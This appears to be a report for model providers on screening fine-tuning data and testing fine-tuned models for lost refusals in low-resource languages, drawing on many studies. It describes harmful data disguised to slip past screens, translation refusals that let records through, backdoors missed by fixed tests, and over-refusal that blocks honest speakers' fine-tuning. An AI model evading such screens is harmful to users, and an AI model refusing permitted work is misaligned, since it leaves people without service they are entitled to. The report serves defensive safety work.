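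Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a shift of this kind inside three chat models. They compared the models' internal states on harmful and harmless prompts in ten major languages, and used the difference to give each new prompt a harm score. In six low-resource languages, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba, the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but harmful prompts scored lower than they did in the major languages. Cut-offs set on the major languages could fit poorly, and one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved the F1 score. A guard model that reads only the text may need many more examples.

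The problem also affects models that report a probability for each possible answer. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of these models on tasks that included content safety. For each model, they set a confidence cut-off so that the English answers it accepted were 95% accurate. With the same cut-offs, accuracy was 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, about twice the English error rate. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but the models' confidence fell by only 1.8. On safety tasks in Swahili, confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy did.

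General measures of calibration can miss a cut-off that fails in some languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model, on sorting requests to a voice assistant. Jev's calibration error stayed low across languages, but a 95% guarantee set in US English held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Anyone running a screen therefore needs to know the error rates at the cut-off it will use.

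The right threshold adjustment can differ even between two classifiers from the same developer. The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in its Indic group, compared with 22.1% in English, but missed 5.8% of the harmful ones. Its successor, HaloGuard 2.0, misses more than a fifth of harmful responses in Hindi. An owner might need to raise the Hindi cut-off for the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 and lower it for HaloGuard 2.0.

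### Setting a cut-off from a labelled sample

Accuracy is a poor target for a screen because harmful records are rare. In the file with 100 harmful records among 10,000, a screen that labelled everything safe would be 99% accurate. It is better to choose a target for recall and then check how much harmless text the screen flags.

Suppose the owner wants to catch at least 90% of harmful pairs in Amharic and has 200 labelled examples of them. If the cut-off is set so that 20 of these examples score below it, true recall would fall short of 90% about half the time because of sampling error.

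To be 95% sure that a cut-off catches at least 90% of harmful pairs, the owner needs one that misses at most 12 of the 200 examples. If a cut-off really missed 10% of harmful pairs, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer misses would be about 3%, and the chance of seeing 13 or fewer would be nearly 6%. With 50 examples, the cut-off may miss only one. With fewer than 29, even a cut-off that catches every example does not give 95% confidence.

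The owner then measures how often the screen flags pairs labelled harmless at that cut-off. If it flags far more than customers or reviewers could tolerate, the classifier covers the language poorly, and no cut-off will solve the problem.

The number of labelled items needed depends on whether the owner wants to meet the accuracy target on average or with confidence. Du and colleagues set a new cut-off for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy. Accuracy on new items was 93.7% with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, so 200 seems like plenty.

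Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, used three commercial services to sort voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. Cut-offs fitted to that target had an average error rate of just over 5% on new items, but individual cut-offs exceeded 5% about half the time. With a method that requires 90% confidence, 300 labels per language produced a usable cut-off in 63% and 55% of trials on two services, but only 11% on the third. Sorting requests is a different task from detecting harm, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

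A stricter cut-off also leaves more cases for someone else to decide. To restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, Du and colleagues could accept only 60% of their models' answers, compared with 85% in English.

The sample also has to resemble what people write. In all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues, models were more accurate on text translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items. On a Tamil reading test, accuracy dropped from its English level by 15.3 points with human translation and by 6.2 points with language-model translation. On human-translated toxic text in Swahili, accuracy fell by 37 points. A cut-off set on machine-translated examples may therefore miss far more harm than expected.

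Scores calibrated on a sample in which half the records are harmful will also overstate the risk in a real file, where harm is rarer. If 1% of the records in a file are harmful, a record that scores 0.8 has only about a 4% chance of being harmful, so reviewers shouldn't read the score as the chance that a customer has done something wrong.

### Identifying the language

A separate cut-off for Shona is useful only if the screen can recognise Shona. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than 80 annotators labelled web text in 109 languages and varieties. None of the eight language identifiers tested did well on every kind of text, and older tests had overstated their accuracy on web pages. For many low-resource languages, most of the available training text is religious and very different from a customer's chatbot data.

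The team used an automatic filter to remove stray English lines from the dataset, but had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Nigerian Pidgin, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because the filter removed too much text in those languages.

Language identifiers tend to mistake a small language for a bigger one. Most of the errors that *ConLID* (2025) examined were of this kind, and its identifier mistook one variety of Quichua from Ecuador for 15 different languages. *CHALIS* (2026) highlights errors as especially likely when a language has a better-resourced close relative or when text is written in a script other than the language's usual one. Researchers interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said that identifiers confuse Tamil mixed with English with Kannada mixed with English, and Maghrebi Arabic with Farsi or Urdu.

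In the invented example, a screen that mistook Shona for English would miss 36.9% of the harm.

A provider can ask customers which languages their files contain and compare the answers with the identifier's results. It should identify the language of the prompt and the response separately, since they may differ. If the identifier is unsure, it is safer to apply the strictest cut-off among the plausible languages. Some text has no single correct label. When several annotators labelled the same line for CommonLID, more than half of their disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic.

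### Translating before screening

Translating data into English before screening it requires no labelled harmful examples in the customer's language, but it requires a good translator and a classifier that works well in English. The gap between a classifier's English and African-language scores in Azime and colleagues' test suggests whether translation could help it.

The most direct evidence comes from *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta-led study of toxic posts and comments written by people in 17 languages. Translating text into English and then classifying it beat the best available classifier in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had not been trained on data from the same source, but in only three of seven when it had. The study picked the best combination of translator and classifier for each language after seeing the results, which favors translation because there were more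 combinations to choose from. With one fixed classifier, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped least in languages with little text and poor translation quality, which are the languages where a provider most needs an alternative. It can therefore widen the gap between well-covered and poorly covered languages even while it raises average performance. The study measured how well each method ranked toxic text above harmless text, so a provider would still have to set a cut-off for translated text.

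Yao and colleagues found larger gains in African languages on a different task. They tested the three services on everyday assistant requests that people had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Machine translation into English raised the services' accuracy from 84% to 89%, from 70% to 92% and from 81% to 91%. Such requests are easier to translate than slang or a veiled threat.

Translation can soften harmful content or add harm that wasn't in the original. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) calls these errors deleted and added toxicity, and focuses on added toxicity because users of translation find it more troubling. In screening, deleted toxicity lets harmful examples through, while added toxicity blocks honest customers. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation is especially unreliable for dialects,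 mixed languages and languages with complex word forms. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) notes that when Singlish is translated, harm that is implied or depends on context may disappear.

A language model may also refuse to translate harmful text. If a screen treats the refusal as the translation, it will find nothing harmful and pass the record. When the HaloGuard 1.0 team built its training data, it typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful records in a language to refusals, and more in low-resource languages. The team caught refusals by comparing each output with 16 standard refusal phrases. Refusals had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1, while real translations scored 0.40 to 0.61.

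That check is harder to use on training pairs because the response may be a correctly translated refusal. Translating the prompt and response separately helps, since a refusal in place of the prompt almost certainly comes from the translator. The screen should then record no verdict for the pair and send it to another check. In the Meta study, fine-tuning a model specifically for translation reduced refusals in every language but sometimes made toxicity detection worse in low-resource ones.

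Translation also takes more compute than classification. For a file of 10,000 pairs with 400 tokens each, the translator has to generate about four million tokens, while a classifier outputs only a label for each pair. Running the classifier on the original as well as the translation adds little compute and may catch harm that the translator softened.

### Asking another model

A second classifier helps only if it catches harm that the first one misses. Suppose we run the weak classifier from the file example, which has a recall of 0.30, with another that has a recall of 0.40, and both have an over-flagging rate of 0.05. If their errors are independent and the screen flags a record when either model does, combined recall rises to 0.58 and over-flagging to almost 0.10. The difference between the harmful and clean files grows only from 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations. If the second classifier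 catches everything the first does and a little more, combined recall is just 0.40.

The two classifiers are likely to share errors because guard models with wide coverage rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data, as Sabadin and colleagues point out. Models built on the same base can also share a weakness. In Du and colleagues' test, all eight models based on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The second classifier should therefore have a different base and different training data. An owner can check the overlap by counting the labelled harmful pairs that both classifiers miss.

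OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier described in *Omnilingual MT*, is one candidate for screening poorly covered languages because it supports 1,600 languages. A version trained only on English and Spanish had an average AUROC of 0.82 across 30 languages. However, OmniTOX detects toxic language, so it may miss harmful instructions that contain none.

A strong general-purpose model usually gives a better second opinion than a dedicated guard, because such models outperformed dedicated guards in Azime and colleagues' African-language test. In the Meta study, traditional toxicity classifiers did beat a language model judge in six of seven cases on translated text in low-resource languages. But the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The main drawbacks of those models are still that they cost more and sometimes return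 no verdict.

### Review by speakers

A speaker who knows the local context can catch harmful text that translation and a second model both miss. One Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burqa. Speakers can also recognize harmless text that a model wrongly flags. Another expert said that models associate "Allahu Akbar" with terrorism because of how Western media use it, although people say it in everyday joy and sorrow.

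Reading a whole file is rarely practical, but reading a small sample of the flagged records can reveal much more than counting the flags. The weak classifier flagged 525 records in the harmful file, of which 30 were harmful. A speaker who read 50 of the flagged records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful record, while counting flags alone would have stopped the file about 3% of the time. At a minute per record, reading the sample would take less than an hour.

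This works only if the classifier catches some of the harm. If it can't process the language at all, its flags are no better than a random sample, and a speaker would have to read about 300 records for the same 95% chance. A provider should probably include some unflagged records in every review, because only those can reveal this failure.

A single harmful record doesn't prove bad intent, and one reader's verdict may not be enough. Having three people read a sample of 50 would take about two and a half hours in total, plus the time to find and train them. Azime and colleagues paid their labellers more than the local average daily wage and gave them safety training, extra time, breaks and access to support. The provider also needs the customer's permission for people to read the file.

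Poor staffing can make human review unreliable. A former employee of a social media company told Shahid and colleagues that the company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, for a region with many dialects and political contexts. A provider should ask reviewers whether they understand the dialect before counting their verdicts.

### Identity checks and refusals

An identity check examines the customer instead of the data. It can deter people who intend harm and make it harder for them to return under a new name after a ban. It won't find harmful examples that an honest customer collected by accident, and a verified customer can still upload a harmful file. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much such checks reduce harmful fine-tuning.

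The checks cost little per file because a provider can reuse the result, but they exclude people who lack the required documents or work for informal organisations. If a provider requires them only for certain languages, it treats speakers of those languages as suspects because its classifier is weak. A fairer trigger would be a feature of the fine-tuning job, such as access to an especially capable model.

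Only refusing the job guarantees that the file will do no damage on the provider's service. Refusal costs almost nothing to run, but honest customers don't get the fine-tuned model they wanted. It also depends on accurate language identification, since the provider could refuse a Tamil file misidentified as Kannada or accept a Shona file misidentified as English.

### Who bears the cost of caution

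There is a strong case for caution, because a provider that doesn't know its recall in a language can't honestly say that it has screened the file. If the harm spreads, users in every language face a risk they didn't agree to.

Speakers of a poorly covered language may have the most to lose from a harmful model. Sabadin and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues (2024), who found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content. A lenient screen could leave these speakers with even less protection.

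Speakers of these languages also often need fine-tuning most, because the original models work worst for them. A company that wants an English chatbot can often use an existing model, but a clinic that wants one in Hausa may have to train it on its own examples. Refusing all fine-tuning in Hausa would leave the clinic with the worse original model.

A provider that blocks fine-tuning in poorly covered languages also blocks training that can make a model safer. After Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth on their prompts and responses, its score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The model also gave more proper refusals and fewer garbled answers.

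The case for blocking a language is also weaker if harmful files are rare. If one file in 1,000 is harmful, refusing all 1,000 turns away 999 honest customers to stop one harmful file. Having a speaker spend 50 minutes on each file would take about 830 hours, which is expensive but lets the honest customers use the service. A provider can cut that cost by reviewing only files flagged using translation or a second model, at the risk of missing some harmful ones.

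Less drastic measures also burden these customers. In the invented example, a screen that catches as much harm in Shona as in English flags three times as much harmless text in Shona. If the screen were set to match the false alarm rates instead, it would miss three times as much harm in Shona. Yao and colleagues note that when a system sends more cases in some languages to a person, speakers of those languages can wait longer. They recommend publishing, for each language, the share of cases the system handles automatically. For a fine-tuning service, the equivalent would be publishing the share of files it stops, how long reviews take and how often a reviewer overturns the decision.

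Blocking a language is harder to justify when the provider can translate the file reasonably well or find a speaker to read a sample. Small providers may be unable to do either for some languages, and then a temporary refusal is defensible, particularly for a capable model with many users. The provider should tell customers that it is refusing because its own screening doesn't cover the language well enough, and set a date to test the language again. Once it has collected a first set of 200 harmful examples and at least as many harmless ones, it could replace the refusal with a measured cut-off or establish that the language needs a different classifier.

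## Testing the model after training

Even a well-calibrated screen misses some harmful examples. Harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, and they contain nothing for a screen to flag. People can also disguise harmful data to get it past a screen. A provider therefore needs to test the trained model as well as the data. Microsoft and OpenAI both do this, but their guides don't list the languages they test in.

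The choice of test languages matters because fine-tuning can make a model less safe in one language while leaving its safety unchanged, or even improving it, in another. Some repairs have worked in several languages, though they often made the model refuse more harmless requests or weakened its general abilities. No one seems to have tried such a repair on a model damaged by harmful examples in a low-resource language.

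### Harmless examples in nine languages

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, by Will Hawkins and colleagues, provides the best evidence that English tests can mislead. The researchers used a language model to generate 1,000 harmless English examples, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time. They evaluated 357 models in total, counting repeated runs and different settings.

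Each model answered 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its training language. Native speakers had corrected the translated requests. The team translated the answers back into English, and an automatic judge decided whether the model had complied.

After training on Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its violation rate in English generally fell after training in other languages. A provider that tested only in English would probably have concluded that fine-tuning had done no harm.

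The size of the change also depended on how strongly training altered the model. The team used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts only the small matrices A and B. The ratio α/r sets how much they count, and it was 8 in the main experiments. The team repeated some runs with a gentler ratio of 2. These are violation rates for the smallest models, in percent:

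| Model | Training language | English: before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 | Training language: before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
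| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Training on the same Hindi examples more than doubled Gemma's violation rate in English but more than halved Qwen's. Qwen also answered fewer harmless requests after training, so its violation rate probably fell because it was getting worse at answering any request. At the stronger setting, Llama became less safe in English after Hindi training but appeared safer in Hindi, so testing only in the training language can also mislead.

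Ratios such as "fourfold" partly reflect low starting rates. After training on Portuguese data at the stronger setting, Gemma 3 1B's violation rate rose 3.4-fold in Portuguese and 2.4-fold in English, but the increase was 42 to 43 percentage points in both languages.

A check of general ability wouldn't have revealed the loss of safety. As the models became less safe, some scored higher on a short test of general knowledge and others scored lower.

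These results probably overstate the risk for a large hosted model. The models were small, and Hawkins and colleagues chose a main setting with an effective learning rate of about 0.0004 to make sure the models changed. After Portuguese training, Gemma 3 1B's English violation rate rose by only 7 points with the gentler setting, compared with 42 with the main one. The team also used the gentler setting to train three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on English and Hindi data. The English violation rate rose for Llama and fell for the two Qwen models. In Poppi and colleagues' test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed safe in English after training on harmless data.

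The Irish results are the least reliable. Reviewers found that 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Only 74% of the answers in Irish and Tagalog kept their meaning when translated back into English for the judge.

### A rise in Korean without Korean data

Testing in English and the training language can still miss damage in other languages. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Qwen3Guard then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, but the English rate did not clearly change. When the team replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%. The rate also rose by 8 to 12 percentage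 points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were never in the training data.

Part of this rise came from the classifier. In one training run, it measured an increase of 14.1 points in Korean. Three native speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which model had written each answer, found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers also read some of the answers and found no clear increase.

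The classifier also flagged more of the model's Korean answers to harmless requests after fine-tuning, an increase of 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style. Hawkins and colleagues also used an automatic judge, so some of the changes they measured may also reflect a change in style.

By Qwen3Guard's labels, the rate of harmful answers in Swahili barely changed, but the refusal rate fell by 9.3 points. The model gave more answers that were neither refusals nor clearly harmful. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss this change.

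### Comparing refusals across languages

Zhang and colleagues found that models often don't follow the expected pattern of being safest in English and weakest in low-resource languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek model with particular randomness settings. They gave each configuration 315 harmful prompts, ten times each in each of ten languages.

Of the 22 configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, 16 are Grok, four are DeepSeek and two are Claude. The same model can appear with up to four settings, so there are fewer than 22 distinct models. The Grok models had an average violation rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

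Failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain Grok's result. Only 2.2% of its answers showed incomprehension, and its violation rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in any low-resource language. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English, but this time they included more GPT models and fewer Grok models. The researchers don't know why.

Open models also differ in whether they fail more often in English or in translation. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama 3.3 70B had a violation rate of 13.0% on English prompts and 5.3% on translations of them, while Olmo 3.1 32B had rates of 0.0% and 13.7%. Low-resource languages still need testing, since *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found very little of the English refusal signal in four African languages. But a provider can't predict which languages a given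 model will fail in from the amount of text in each language.

#### Why to compare with the original model

A raw violation rate mixes the model's weaknesses with those of the test. Zhang and colleagues' formula, which separates the two, shows why comparing a model with itself before fine-tuning helps. For one prompt in one language, the log-odds of a safe answer are

α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

where θ and δ describe the model and β, γ and τ describe the difficulty of the prompt and language. Fine-tuning changes the model but not the prompt, so subtracting the "before" value from the "after" value removes all three difficulty terms:

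α[(θ + δ)after − (θ + δ)before]

Differences between languages are still hard to interpret. Suppose α is 1 and fine-tuning lowers θ + δ by 1 in two languages. The share of safe answers might fall from 98% to 95% in one language and from 73% to 50% in the other. The loss of robustness is the same, but the violation rate rises by 3 points in the first language and 23 in the second.

The formula also assumes that a prompt's α, its power to separate safer models from less safe ones, is the same in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that on mathematics and general knowledge tests, α carried over between languages much less well than difficulty did. The same may be true of safety prompts.

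#### Faulty prompts and changeable answers

Even a widely used test can contain bad prompts. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations that Zhang and colleagues used, and found problems with 11% of them. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". An automatic judge also rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and a model that answers such a prompt hasn't failed. One of the 45 was a request for advice on protecting a credit card from criminals.

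Models also gave less consistent answers in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on another. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 20% of the time, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With ten attempts, the chance falls to 11%.

### A usable test

A provider could test a fine-tuned model as follows:

1. Choose English, every training language, the main languages of the model's users, and at least three unrelated languages, including one with little text.
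2. In each language, prepare about 300 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, some of which resemble harmful requests. Have native speakers correct the translations and remove requests that have lost their harmful meaning.
3. Give the same requests to the original and fine-tuned models with the same settings. Collect several answers to each request.
4. Record whether each answer is harmful, a refusal or neither. Separately, score whether it is in the right language and makes sense.
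5. Ask a native speaker to judge a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Include the requests on which the classifier's verdict changed.
6. Compare the two models within each language, and set a maximum violation rate for deployment as well as a maximum increase.

The separate score for answer quality shows whether a model is properly refusing a request or failing to understand it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, warns that these two behaviors offer very different guarantees of safety.

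The maximum violation rate matters because fine-tuning isn't the only source of risk. If a model answers 20% of harmful requests in Hausa both before and after training, the customer's data did no measurable damage, but the model may still be unfit to deploy.

To judge whether an increase could be due to chance, the provider can use McNemar's test, as in the Tamil diagnosis. Suppose that, on one attempt at each of 300 requests, the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 21 that the original handled safely, and safe answers to 5 that the original got wrong. The violation rate has risen by 5.3 points, and the test result is

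(|21 − 5| − 1)² / (21 + 5) = 8.7

This is well above the usual cut-off of 3.84. But with ten languages and independent results, that cut-off would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. A cut-off of 7.9 reduces this to about 5%, and the increase in this example still exceeds it.

The computing cost is modest, and usually less than the cost of native speakers' time. Nikkumbh and colleagues' full test in four languages took 2,463 requests and about 1.4 million tokens per model.

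A fixed set of requests can miss a backdoor or an unusual kind of harm. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the training data and chooses tests to suit it. The agent caught 50% of harmful fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, so it is useful alongside the other checks but does not replace them.

### Limiting the damage during training

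The simplest way to protect refusals is to change the model less. Nikkumbh and colleagues applied only a quarter of the change that fine-tuning had made to Tiny Aya, and the Korean violation rate rose by 4.0 points instead of 12.7. But the full change had made the model worse at the task it was trained for, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement from a successful fine-tune would remain. Hawkins and colleagues' gentler setting reduced the damage in some cases, but not for Gemma 3 1B in Hindi.

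The direction of the change matters as well as its size. When Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes as large as the real one, the Korean violation rate barely changed. Hawkins and colleagues found that training in English usually shifted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests further than training in other languages did, but often changed the models' violation rates least.

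SafeGrad, a method that Nikkumbh and colleagues tested, limits change in the directions that weaken refusals. At each step, it compares the update that the customer's data calls for, g, with the update that would preserve a set of refusals, s. If the two conflict, meaning that g·s is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g − (g·s / ‖s‖²)s

For example, if g is (3, −2) and s is (0, 1), then g·s is −2 and the update becomes (3, 0). The model still learns from the customer's data in the first direction but no longer moves against the refusals in the second. This method recalculates what to protect at every step, unlike freezing a fixed set of parameters, which failed in Poppi and colleagues' experiment.

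A simpler option is to add refusals to the training file. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of the original model's own refusals in English, Korean and Chinese, and added either one or five copies of each. These are the results in percent, averaged over two training runs for each method:

| Training | Korean answers flagged | Chinese answers flagged | English answers flagged | Harmless English requests refused |
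|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| One copy of the refusals | 8.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| Five copies | 6.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |

Five copies of the added refusals brought the Korean rate almost back to its original level, but the model refused 50% more harmless English requests than the original did. SafeGrad avoided this increase but repaired less of the damage. The added refusals used different prompts from the test, but both sets came from the same collection, and nobody read the repaired models' answers. Some of the advantage of adding refusals may therefore come from phrases that the classifier labels as safe.

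In a second experiment, the team trained the model to summarise news. Its summaries improved, but the Korean rate still rose by 4.5 points. Adding five copies of the refusals lowered the rate by 5.6 points without making the summaries worse, whereas SafeGrad made no clear difference. Adding refusals is the better choice for a provider with time to try only one repair, as long as the provider also measures how many harmless requests the model refuses.

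### Retraining refusals afterwards

A provider can also teach a damaged model to refuse again. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama models from which other developers had removed the internal signal behind refusals. They retrained them on harmful requests, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. Some runs used only English and others used twelve European languages. These are the violation rates in percent:

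| Model | English | Six major languages | Six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, refusals removed | 74.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| Retrained in English | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Retrained in all twelve | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama 70B, refusals removed | 81.1 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Retrained in English | 0.1 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Retrained in all twelve | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The researchers conclude that English training isn't enough. The larger model's violation rate in Slovenian was still 19.8% after English training, which supports this. In the smaller model, English training led to lower violation rates in the smaller languages than training in all twelve languages did, but it also made the model much more likely to reply in the wrong language. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of answers in the language of the request fell by nearly 40%.

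Refusal training in one language carries over unevenly to others. Training the smaller model on English refusals alone cut its violation rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%, while training it on Latvian refusals alone cut the English rate from 74.7% to 35.0%. If a provider finds harmful Latvian examples in a fine-tuning file, training on Latvian refusals alone may not be enough to repair the model in English.

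All twelve languages are European and have far more text than Amharic or Twi. The training and test requests also came from the same automatic process, so the repairs may work less well on requests from other sources.

*How I Aligned Your Model* covers more languages. Its researchers trained several models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models on harmful requests in 60 languages. These are some of the results in percent, before and after:

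| Model | Violation rate | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The models improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. However, all three got worse at mathematics, and Olmo refused many more harmless requests. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

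Safety training can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, with answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Gemma 2 2B's violation rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. About a third of o1-mini's answers were long, careful discussions of sensitive subjects instead of plain refusals.

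When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, Qwen's rate fell to 4.0% and Llama 3 8B's fell from 12.5% to 5.9%. Gemma's was still 12.0%, more than twice its original rate. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which may account for part of the improvement. A provider adding refusals should therefore keep them short and clear, and test the model again afterwards.

None of these repair experiments started with a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues used harmless data, and Krasnodębska and colleagues' models had lost their refusals through direct editing. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) collects other repairs, such as restoring some of a model's earlier weights, but its case studies cover finance and medicine, not different languages. Repairs may also work less well in low-resource languages, where they are needed most. *LSR* (2026) cites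 an earlier finding that one common kind of safety training cut harmful answers by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

A hosted provider has a safer option because it still holds the original model. If the fine-tuned model fails the test, the provider can discard it, have a speaker of the language check the file, remove the harmful examples and train again from the original with some refusals added. If the new model also fails, the provider should withhold it and tell the customer which languages it failed in.
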